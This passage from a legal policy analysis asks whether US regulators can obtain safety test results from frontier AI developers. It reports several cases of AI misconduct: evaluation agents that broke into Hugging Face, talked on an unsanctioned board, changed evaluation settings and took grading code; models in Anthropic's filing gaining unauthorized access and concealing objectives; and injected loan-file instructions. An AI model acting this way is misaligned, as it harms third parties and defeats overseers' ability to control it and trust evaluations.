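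The agencies' power to punish a provider is less clear than their power to examine it. Section 1867(b) applies the penalties and orders in section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to a "bank service company" as if it were a bank, but the Bank Service Company Act defines that term as a company that banks own. Section 1867(c), which covers outside contractors, provides for regulation and examination but does not mention section 8.

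The agencies could argue that regulating a contractor "to the same extent" as a bank includes penalizing it. They could also use section 8 directly against a contractor that knowingly or recklessly took part in an unsafe practice likely to cause the bank more than a minimal loss. This involvement would be hard to prove against a developer that had only declined to hand over a test report.

In practice, the agencies have relied on agreements. First Data signed one in 1999 to fix its preparations for the Year 2000 computer problem. Jack Henry, a major supplier of bank software, signed another in 2013 over weaknesses in its disaster recovery. Richards doubts that the agencies could use harsher measures. Some providers resisted being examined, but as far as Richards knows, none of those disputes led to a formal test of the law. The agencies can more easily pressure a provider through its client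 banks, which they can criticize for continuing to use it.

### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes the visit as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. The examiners focused on Amazon's backup systems and its ability to keep running after a failure.

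When the Federal Reserve examined an Amazon facility in Virginia, an Amazon employee accompanied the examiners throughout. They could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. When federal officials later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how they would store and use its data, who would have access and for how long, Banking Dive reported.

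Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee broke into data that Capital One, a large bank, kept on Amazon's cloud. The breach affected 106 million people. American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* notes that the same examiners regulated Capital One and did not appear to know about the hack.

That coincidence is weak evidence against the examination, because neither company had discovered the breach yet and the intruder got in through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. But it does show the limits of examining backup systems, since a cloud provider can have excellent backups while a customer leaves data exposed. The OCC later fined Capital One $80 million for poor risk management, because a bank remains responsible for work it has moved to a contractor.

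The agencies disagreed publicly about how far their power went. After the breach, the FDIC's chair, Jelena McWilliams, said the agency had "limited ability" to examine outside providers. The Federal Reserve later hired more staff to examine companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

An AI developer would have at least as much reason as Amazon to restrict copies, because its test reports might describe security flaws that nobody has fixed. Having examiners read the reports on the developer's premises is a sensible compromise, but without a copy of the data they cannot easily recheck a calculation or compare the results with another developer's.

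### Whether the Act covers an AI developer

If a bank uses a frontier model to assess loan applications, whether examiners can question the model's developer depends first on who runs the model.

If the bank sends loan files to the developer's servers and receives assessments, the developer is processing the bank's data under contract. The developer could object that it only supplies a tool and the bank does the assessing. That objection is fairly weak, because the agencies have examined suppliers of banking software for decades. It is much stronger if the bank downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, because the developer then does no work for the bank after publishing the model.

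Many banks buy models through a cloud company. If the cloud company hosts the model, it provides the service, and the developer may never see the bank's data. Supervisors could argue that the words "by contract or otherwise" cover subcontractors. But a developer that has only licensed its model to the cloud company would have a good counterargument, because it performs no service for the bank.

| How the bank gets the model | Who runs it | Case for examining the developer |
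|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The developer | Strong for banking tasks |
| Through a cloud company | Usually the cloud company | Weak if the developer only licenses the model |
| Inside another vendor's fraud-detection product | The vendor or its subcontractor | Fairly strong if the developer processes the bank's data |
| As a free download | The bank | Very weak |

Even in the strongest case, the Act covers only the developer's performance of the service. Shearman & Sterling's *Fintechs May Be Subject To The Bank Service Company Act* (2021) explains that an examination centers on the services provided and the main technological and operational controls. Examiners could ask how the developer protects loan files, how it tests a new version before the bank receives it, and what happens if its servers fail. They would have no obvious reason to ask about a version that only hospitals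 use.

Some test results for the whole model would still be relevant, because the bank uses the same model as everyone else. A borrower could hide an instruction in a loan file telling the model to approve the application. Examiners could ask how often the model obeys hidden instructions, even if the developer tested this with emails or web pages. If the bank uses the model as an agent on its own network, they could also ask how often it takes unauthorized actions or tries to get around its restrictions.

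As with cars and medical devices, results on biological weapons would not be relevant, and a developer could reasonably refuse to hand them over. If the bank had built the model itself, examiners could have asked for those results too, because they can examine all of a bank's affairs.

Tests of hacking ability matter if the model works inside the bank's network, where it could do damage, but they matter much less if it only summarizes documents and has no access to other systems.

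The Act might also let the agencies require tests that a developer has not run, because section 1867(d) lets them issue rules and orders to carry out the Act. They used this authority in a 2021 rule that requires a provider to tell its client banks as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more. Richards considers the rule a sensible use of the Act because it solves a specific problem at little cost.

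The same logic could support a rule requiring AI providers to test for hidden instructions in loan files. A rule requiring biological tests would be much harder to connect to banking, and courts are skeptical of agencies that find broad new powers in old statutes.

The Act covers companies that work for banks, so a developer can also avoid it altogether by not selling to them. Banks would be no safer from a criminal who used that developer's model to attack them.

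### Whether any agency has examined an AI developer

No agency appears to have announced an examination of a frontier developer under the Act, or to have said publicly that it could demand safety tests of a whole model. An examination could have taken place without the public knowing, since the agencies keep their reports and their list of the largest providers secret.

Bank regulators have already responded to one frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give the banks time to strengthen their defenses, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, regulators and banks were testing the new technology themselves. Because Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos, any testing of that model presumably depended on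 the company's cooperation.

A regulator that tests a model directly can learn things that a developer's report would leave out. But with only ordinary access, it would not see the developer's failed tests or results from earlier versions.

In June, Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said supervisors were focused on technology service providers because smaller banks may depend on the same software and infrastructure, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026). Michelle Bowman said the Federal Reserve was working with service providers and banks to understand AI tools that find security flaws. Neither official claimed power over AI developers in these remarks, but Gould's reasoning would apply to those developers if thousands of banks came to rely on two or three models.

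### Getting test results by contract

Banks can also demand test results from a developer as a condition of buying its model. A contract might require the developer to supply safety test results for each new version, warn the bank before changing the model, report serious failures and give the bank's auditors access. Bank examiners can read whatever the bank has received, even if the contract has a confidentiality clause.

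Supervisors encourage banks to manage vendors this way, and SR 26-2 applies the same approach to vendors' models, except generative and agentic AI. In September 2026, four agencies proposed guidance on risks from outside companies. It would replace more detailed guidance from 2023 and give banks more freedom to tailor their checks to each vendor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated activities on their behalf. The agencies are taking comments until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

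The contract route works badly when the vendor has more bargaining power than the bank. A bank that pays $2 million a year to a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion provides 0.004% of that revenue. If the bank asks for full safety test results, the developer can offer a public summary and let the bank decide whether to buy. A very large bank could probably negotiate better terms.

Small banks already have this trouble with core providers, the companies that run their main account software. Regulators said in September that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks on vendors (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). An AI developer with customers in every industry has less reason to cooperate than core providers, which depend on banks for much of their business.

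McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and cannot really see into, and urges them to ask vendors hard questions. The advice is good, but a small bank may not get answers. Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that community bank executives said regulators need to set standards to address the added risk.

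The FDIC wants to create an independent body to set standards and help certify whether banks' vendors meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). A developer could then submit one set of evidence instead of answering thousands of questionnaires. The plan would be most useful if the standards specified which tests an AI vendor must run and let client banks see the results, because a bank couldn't tell from a certificate alone how often the model makes mistakes.

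### The gap at the credit union regulator

Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, often rely on outside companies for AI. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), can examine credit unions but not their technology providers. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA the power to examine those providers. Congress had not done so by February 2025, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the recommendation.

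One AI provider told GAO that credit unions using its lending model had reported a 40% increase in credit approvals for women and people of color. The NCUA could look at each credit union's records to check whether those loans were being repaid. But it could not examine the provider to find out how the model had been tested, or whether the results held across all the provider's customers.

GAO also found that the NCUA's guidance on model risk was too limited to explain how credit unions should manage AI models. The NCUA generally agreed to improve it. Better guidance would help credit unions ask vendors the right questions, but small lenders would still have little power to make vendors answer.

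The NCUA had temporary authority over providers while the financial industry prepared for the Year 2000 problem, but it expired at the end of 2001. Credit union trade groups have opposed restoring it, partly because their members would pay for the examinations and bank agencies already examine many of the same companies. The overlap is a good reason for the agencies to share reports, but sharing does not help with a vendor that serves only credit unions.

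### Critical providers in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom have newer laws that let financial regulators oversee technology companies directly. Both focus on a few providers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, European financial authorities designate certain technology providers as critical. They consider how many important institutions depend on a provider, whether those institutions use it for essential functions, and how easily they could replace it. The lead overseer can then demand information from a designated provider, investigate it and inspect its premises.

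A provider that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €548,000 a day, or roughly €100 million in total. The overseer can't impose this penalty on a provider for ignoring its recommendations for fixing a problem, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the provider.

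DORA also strengthens the contract route. When a provider supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the financial firm and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. Unlike a small American bank, a small European bank therefore does not have to negotiate for those rights.

The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's inclusion means the EU already oversees part of a company that develops frontier models. The overseer could ask how Google tests a model that banks use through its cloud. But DORA concerns the resilience of the financial sector's technology, so a request for biological test results would have the same problem as in the United States. The authorities update the list every year and could add a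 specialist AI developer if enough banks came to depend on it.

The UK Treasury designates companies as critical third parties when their failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. Under rules in force since January 1, 2025, a designated company must report serious incidents, assess itself every year and regularly test whether it can keep its services running in a severe disruption. The regulators can demand information, commission an expert review and place limits on the services the company provides to financial firms.

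| | US Bank Service Company Act | EU's DORA | UK regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any that performs a covered service for a bank | Those that European authorities designate | Those that the Treasury designates |
| Penalty for refusing to cooperate | Uncertain for outside contractors | Up to 1% of average daily turnover, each day | Public censure or limits on services |
| AI developers named | None publicly | Google's cloud business, but no specialist developer on the first list | None by January 2026 |

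By January 2026, more than a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any company. That month, a House of Commons committee criticized the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on most. A designated AI developer would have to test whether banks could keep using its model during a cyberattack or a power failure, but not whether a criminal could use the model to carry out such an attack.

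## Five other agencies: aviation, consumer products, communications, securities and cyber incidents

Bank supervisors can question an AI developer only about its work for banks. Five other federal agencies have different responsibilities. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous household goods, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone companies and radio equipment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to disclose information to their investors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, collects reports of cyberattacks. The answers to the six questions from the salt case differ by agency.

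| | FAA | CPSC | FCC | SEC | CISA, once its rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Applicants for aircraft certificates | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer products | Phone carriers; makers of radio-emitting equipment | Companies that offer securities to the public | Certain companies in 16 critical sectors |
| What triggers the duty? | An application | Signs of a serious hazard | An FCC order, or the sale of equipment | A public offering, then a listing | A substantial cyber incident |
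| What must the company hand over? | Tests and design evidence | A report on the product and the hazard | Business information; radio tests | An account of material risks | An account of the attack |
| When? | Before approval | Within 24 hours | By the date in the order; before sale | Before the shares go on sale, then regularly | Within 72 hours |
| Under what penalty? | No certificate | Up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series | Fines; a ban on sale | Fines, and lawsuits by investors | A subpoena, then a court order |
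| Who sees it? | Mostly the FAA | Mostly the CPSC | The FCC; some filings are public | Everyone | Federal agencies |

### Aircraft systems that learn

Of the five agencies, the FAA has the clearest power to make a company run new tests. Under 49 U.S.C. 44704, it approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and it can require the applicant to run any tests the agency considers necessary for safety. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) says that a manufacturer that wants to add AI to an aircraft with a standard certificate has to get the aircraft certified again.

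The FAA has no separate rules for AI. It applies its existing requirement that every system perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. For ordinary software, engineers meet this standard partly by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfills it, such as the line that sounds a required alarm below 500 feet. They can't do this for a neural network that recognizes runways, because nobody can identify which part of the network does the recognizing. The FAA acknowledges that its software guidance is inadequate for such systems, and suggests extensive stress tests of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

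Tests alone cannot show that a system is reliable enough for the most critical functions. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the FAA's guidance sets a target of no more than about one per billion flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Setting that chance at 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n, so a company would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show the required rate with 95% confidence. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight. Simulators can supply many of those hours, but only for conditions engineers thought to simulate. This is a good reason for the FAA's plan to start with low-risk functions, experimental aircraft and small drones.

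The FAA also distinguishes software that finishes learning before it is installed from software that keeps learning in flight. A company can test a fixed version and repeat the safety work for each update. Software that keeps changing has no final version to test, and the roadmap treats it as a research topic. Under the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), anyone proposing an adaptive autopilot has to coordinate with the agency, which was still drafting its policy in March.

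Without a general standard, the FAA works out the necessary evidence with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, hoped to publish a machine learning standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report released that month (2026) still listed it as in development. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes US and European policies that do not yet match, so applicants may also need different evidence abroad.

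A bill before the U.S. Congress would make the FAA publish a plan to improve issue papers and decide how far each applicant could rely on industry standards. The bill has bipartisan support, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

If an aircraft maker built a cockpit assistant on a frontier model, the FAA could ask how often the assistant misheard air traffic controllers. The maker would need the model developer's help to answer. But the roadmap covers only flight safety and treats AI's wider effects on society as outside the agency's authority. If a developer sought certification, the FAA could obtain tests of how its frontier model performs in an aircraft, but not tests of dangers unrelated to flight.

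### Software as a consumer product

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers any "article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use. It excludes several products that other agencies regulate, including cars, aircraft and medical devices. The word "article" suggests a physical object, but whether software alone can qualify is unsettled.

Software inside a physical product is much easier to classify. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them with a wave could activate by accident and delay a warning. The company fixed the alarms with a software update.

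Section 15(b) of the Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC immediately when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that their product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, although a company that is unsure whether to report normally has up to ten working days to investigate first. The information can come from the company's own tests. For example, a toymaker whose trials showed that its robot taught children to light matches would have to report this even if no child had been hurt.

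A similar real case arose in November 2025, when the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told the group's testers where to find matches and knives. The bear ran on an OpenAI model. Its maker, FoloToy, would have to decide whether it was required to report a hazard to the CPSC. OpenAI could argue that it had not made any part of the bear, because the model ran on remote servers. That argument would be weaker for a developer whose model ran on a chip inside the toy.

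Even if OpenAI had no duty to report, the CPSC could question it. Section 27(b) of the Act lets the agency order "any person" to answer written questions for a specific regulatory or enforcement purpose. The CPSC could ask what OpenAI had learned from its tests about the model's behavior with children, because the answers would help the agency decide whether the bear was dangerous.

The CPSC would first have to establish that a chatbot people use on their phones was an article. A federal judge in Florida gave some support to a broad view of products in May 2025, when she let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. But that case concerned liability for harm under state law, which doesn't use the federal definition. The CPSC could get answers from a frontier developer about physical hazards in a toy or appliance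 that uses its model, but it probably could not make the developer report hazards in a stand-alone chatbot or hand over tests of its hacking ability.

### Phone networks, radio equipment and AI models

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC demand detailed information from phone carriers and the companies that control them. The agency can also set technical standards for equipment that emits radio energy, including computers, so the servers in an AI company's data center have to meet limits on radio interference. A laboratory can test a server's emissions without learning anything about the model that runs on it.

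The FCC has applied its rules to some uses of AI. In February 2024, it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The month before, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and a phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. The rules cover callers and carriers, whichever tool they use, and the FCC took no such action against the developer of the voice software.

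In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot give an agency new power over companies, so the FCC would have to find a basis for the standard in the Communications Act.

Supporters could point out that the Act covers communication by wire and radio, which is how a chatbot's answers reach its users. They could also cite section 253, which lets the FCC override state rules that effectively prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services. But a state law that makes a developer publish its safety tests doesn't stop any company from providing those services.

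The FCC also has much less power over what the Act calls an "information service" than over phone service. The Act defines an information service as offering a capability for generating, storing or processing information via telecommunications, which describes a chatbot well. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's net neutrality rules because it considered even broadband internet access an information service.

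An older case, *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), damages the FCC's claim more. The agency had ordered makers of digital televisions to include technology that would limit the copying of broadcasts. A federal appeals court ruled that the FCC's general authority over transmissions did not let it control what a receiver did after the transmission ended. A developer that tests a model on its own computers for knowledge of biological weapons may not be communicating with anybody.

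The FCC could demand radio-interference tests for a frontier developer's equipment, and probably information about the AI that the developer supplies to phone carriers. But the FCC has no sound basis for demanding evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 for SEC staff to review before the public saw it. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26.

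The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords and other credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

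Anthropic also warned that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and it called its safeguards "incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It further warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

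These disclosures describe dangers that car, medical and bank regulators have little power to ask about, but the SEC's rules don't require the test results behind the descriptions. Suppose a developer tests whether a model helps novices plan a dangerous experiment. Its filing could say the model gave "meaningful assistance" whether the novices' success rate rose from 10% to 30% or from 10% to 90%, and an investor who read only the filing could not tell which.

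A company also has a lot of freedom over tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The SEC does not check the science to settle such disagreements, and the cover of the prospectus carries a warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

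The legal standard is also a poor measure of danger because it concerns investors' losses. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. At least $9 billion falls on people the disclosure rules were not designed to protect. A $1 billion risk might still be material, but a developer could have good legal grounds for not disclosing a smaller risk that mattered greatly to the public.

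The SEC can sometimes obtain the underlying evidence. Staff reviewing a registration statement can ask for supporting material, including recent engineering reports on the company's products. If the SEC suspects that a company has misled investors, it can subpoena records and testimony. This power extends to private companies that sell securities, such as the blood-testing company Theranos, which the SEC charged with fraud in 2018.

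An investigation of this kind is one of the few ways biological test results could become relevant to a federal agency. If a developer told investors that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, a test in which it did would be evidence that the statement was false. The SEC could therefore obtain a frontier developer's account of its material risks and existing test results that bear on whether that account is true, but it could not order new safety tests or routinely collect the results.

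### Cyber incidents and the break-in at Hugging Face

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but companies' reporting duties depend on a rule that CISA has yet to finish. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize it. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then delayed public meetings until June 2026. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the agency expected to finish in September.

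CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

The proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 critical sectors (PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*). It would apply to any company in those sectors above the government's small-business size limit, and to some smaller ones. Information technology is one of the sectors, and the limit for software publishers was $47 million in annual revenue when CISA made the proposal. Anthropic gives its industry code as 7372, for packaged software, and by Mowshowitz's account took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

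The proposal would therefore almost certainly cover the largest AI developers. The final rule could be narrower, since many commenters asked CISA to reduce its scope. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) also expect changes after the June meetings.

A covered company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Its report would describe the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the methods used and the information affected. The duty falls on the organization that experiences the incident, so a developer whose own AI system is the attacker might not have to report it.

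In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

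| Event | Company | Duty to tell CISA in July 2026 | Duty under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | None | Yes, if it met the criteria for coverage and the harm was substantial |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | None | No, because the incident happened to another company |
| Agents' actions on OpenAI's computers | OpenAI | None | Arguable |

The proposal has an exception for good-faith work that a system's owner has requested, such as a security firm's search for weaknesses. This exception would not excuse Hugging Face from reporting, because Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI's agents to attack it.

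The agents' actions on OpenAI's own computers are harder to classify. Nobody authorized them to change the settings or take the code, so OpenAI lost some control over its systems. But the company could argue that the agents were its software, the code never left its network, and the loss was not substantial. Congress wrote the law with outside attackers and disloyal employees in mind. CISA's new voluntary reporting form, released on November 9, covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions resembles an insider threat, though the term usually refers to a person.

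Even a prompt report from Hugging Face would have left out the most important facts for AI safety. The company could describe how the intruders got in and what they accessed, but it could not see the agents' message board or their reasoning. OpenAI held those records. CISA could ask OpenAI for them, but CIRCIA's subpoena power applies to covered companies that fail to report their own incidents.

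CISA can currently obtain only what a frontier developer volunteers about such an incident. The proposed rule would require the developer to report substantial attacks on itself, but not attacks by its models on others or the results of its safety tests.

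## Whether any of these powers reaches a frontier model as such

The agencies described so far can ask about AI only when it is part of something they regulate, and a frontier model can exist for months before that happens.

Suppose a company called Northfield trains a frontier model called Kestrel. Before release, Northfield runs two evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In one, Kestrel breaks into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. In the other, people with no training in biology try to plan a dangerous experiment. Without Kestrel, 10% of them produce a workable plan, but with its help 35% do. Northfield shares neither result outside the company.

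### From training to use

Northfield releases Kestrel to the public as a chatbot. A national bank then buys access to Kestrel to assess loan applications, a medical software company builds it into a tool for finding strokes on brain scans, and a carmaker puts it into an automated driving system.

| Stage | Who can ask, and whom | What they can ask about | Hacking results | Biological results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
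| Tests inside Northfield | No sectoral regulator | Nothing | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Public chatbot | Probably no sectoral regulator, if the chatbot has no medical purpose | Nothing | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Loan assessments | Bank supervisors can ask the bank, and probably Northfield | How Kestrel performs for the bank | Within reach if Kestrel can act on the bank's network | Out of reach |
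| Stroke detector | The FDA can ask the company that makes the tool | Whether the tool finds strokes and resists attacks | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Driving system | NHTSA can ask the carmaker and Northfield | How Kestrel drives, and its known faults | Within reach only for attacks on cars | Out of reach |

Bank supervisors have the strongest case for demanding the hacking result, as long as Kestrel works as an agent on the bank's network, because seven successful break-ins in ten attempts are good evidence of what could go wrong there. NHTSA would struggle to explain why it needed the results of a test on an office network.

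None of the agencies in the table can get the biological result, even by pooling their files. The combined files would cover how well Kestrel judges borrowers, spots strokes and recognizes pedestrians, but would contain nothing about the 35%.

### The gap before release

Suppose Northfield finishes training in January, releases the chatbot in April and signs the contract with the bank in September. A sectoral regulator cannot demand anything until September, eight months after training ended. By then the public, including any criminals, has had access to Kestrel for five months.

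Waiting until a model is released is also a mistake, because it can do harm during testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. No car, medical device or bank was involved, so no sector regulator had grounds to demand the agents' logs.

If Northfield never sells to a regulated business, the gap in sector regulators' powers never closes. If it publishes Kestrel's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, a regulator that later finds a problem cannot get the copies back.

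California's SB 53 fills a small part of the gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. A summary is much less than the test results, but no federal sectoral regulator can demand even a summary before release.

### Powers that do not depend on a sector

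Some federal powers apply to companies in general, or to anything that affects national security. In a 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI asked whether the government could use such powers to track and license frontier models without new legislation, and its short answer was "no". The Institute deliberately included unlikely options and ranked them all by how useful they might be. The most promising, none of which belongs to a sectoral regulator, were the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency powers over foreign commerce, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers.

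Licensing is much more ambitious than asking for data, though, and the government has already used one of these powers to get test results for frontier models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful general-purpose models to report on their training, their security and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order appears to have relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce said it was collecting safety test results by the end of January 2024.

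Under that order, Northfield would probably have had to report both of Kestrel's results before release. The order covered models that could pose serious security risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Nobody tested the arrangement in court. Opponents argued that the Defense Production Act exists to promote production, not to restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument legally dubious, but points out that Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense-related industries and that continuous reporting was unusual. The power also expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025. A company that willfully refuses to report faces a fine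 of up to $10,000, which is very small for a frontier developer, although the Act also allows a prison term of up to a year.

The FTC is the best placed of the civilian agencies. Its power to order special reports, which it used on the salt producers, covers corporations, not particular products, so it doesn't matter whether Kestrel is on sale yet. In September 2025, the FTC used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested their companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release. It could send Northfield a similar order about Kestrel. As with the SEC, the biological result would be relevant if Northfield had told customers that Kestrel could not help anyone make a weapon.

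Without such a statement, the FTC would have to explain what biological weapons have to do with protecting consumers. The survey quotes commentators who called the FTC's ban on unfair practices an "awkward tool" for such risks, and reports little sign that the agency wanted the job. The FTC also cannot use a special report to make Northfield run a new test, but it could get one through a settlement, since it has made companies with poor data security accept outside audits.

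Export controls can block the export of a model without giving the government much information about it. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain software abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the United States, and it can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by letter. If Northfield needed a license for Kestrel, Commerce could ask for both test results before deciding whether to grant it. But export rules generally don't cover software that a company publishes without restrictions, and a ban on publishing model weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

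Emergency powers over foreign commerce could in theory go further. The survey suggests that the President could use them to make American developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. That would produce new tests, but the law exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether a court would put model weights in that category. More simply, the government could refuse to contract with developers that withhold their evaluations, although a developer with plenty of other customers could forgo those contracts.

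The laws closest to biological evaluations are among the least useful. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and its statute requires the health department to keep those pathogens away from terrorists. According to the survey, courts would probably reject a licensing system for AI models based on that duty alone. Another law makes it a crime to knowingly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the government can ask a judge to stop such help. Northfield could argue that releasing a product with many uses is not the same as knowingly helping a terrorist.

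### Limits on stretching an old statute

Two recent Supreme Court decisions would make it harder for an agency to fill the gap by reading its own statute more broadly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for the government observers who collected data on board. The statute did not say who should pay in that fishery. The Court ended *Chevron*, a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency can still persuade them and they must still respect any discretion that Congress clearly gave the agency.

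If the FDA declared Kestrel a medical device because millions of people ask it about their symptoms, the agency would have to convince a judge that its reading of "intended use" was the best one, since a reasonable reading is no longer enough. Fortune's *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts* (2024) suggested encouraging companies to report AI incidents to regulators or to a neutral body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Such reports could help, but they would not contain Kestrel's evaluations.

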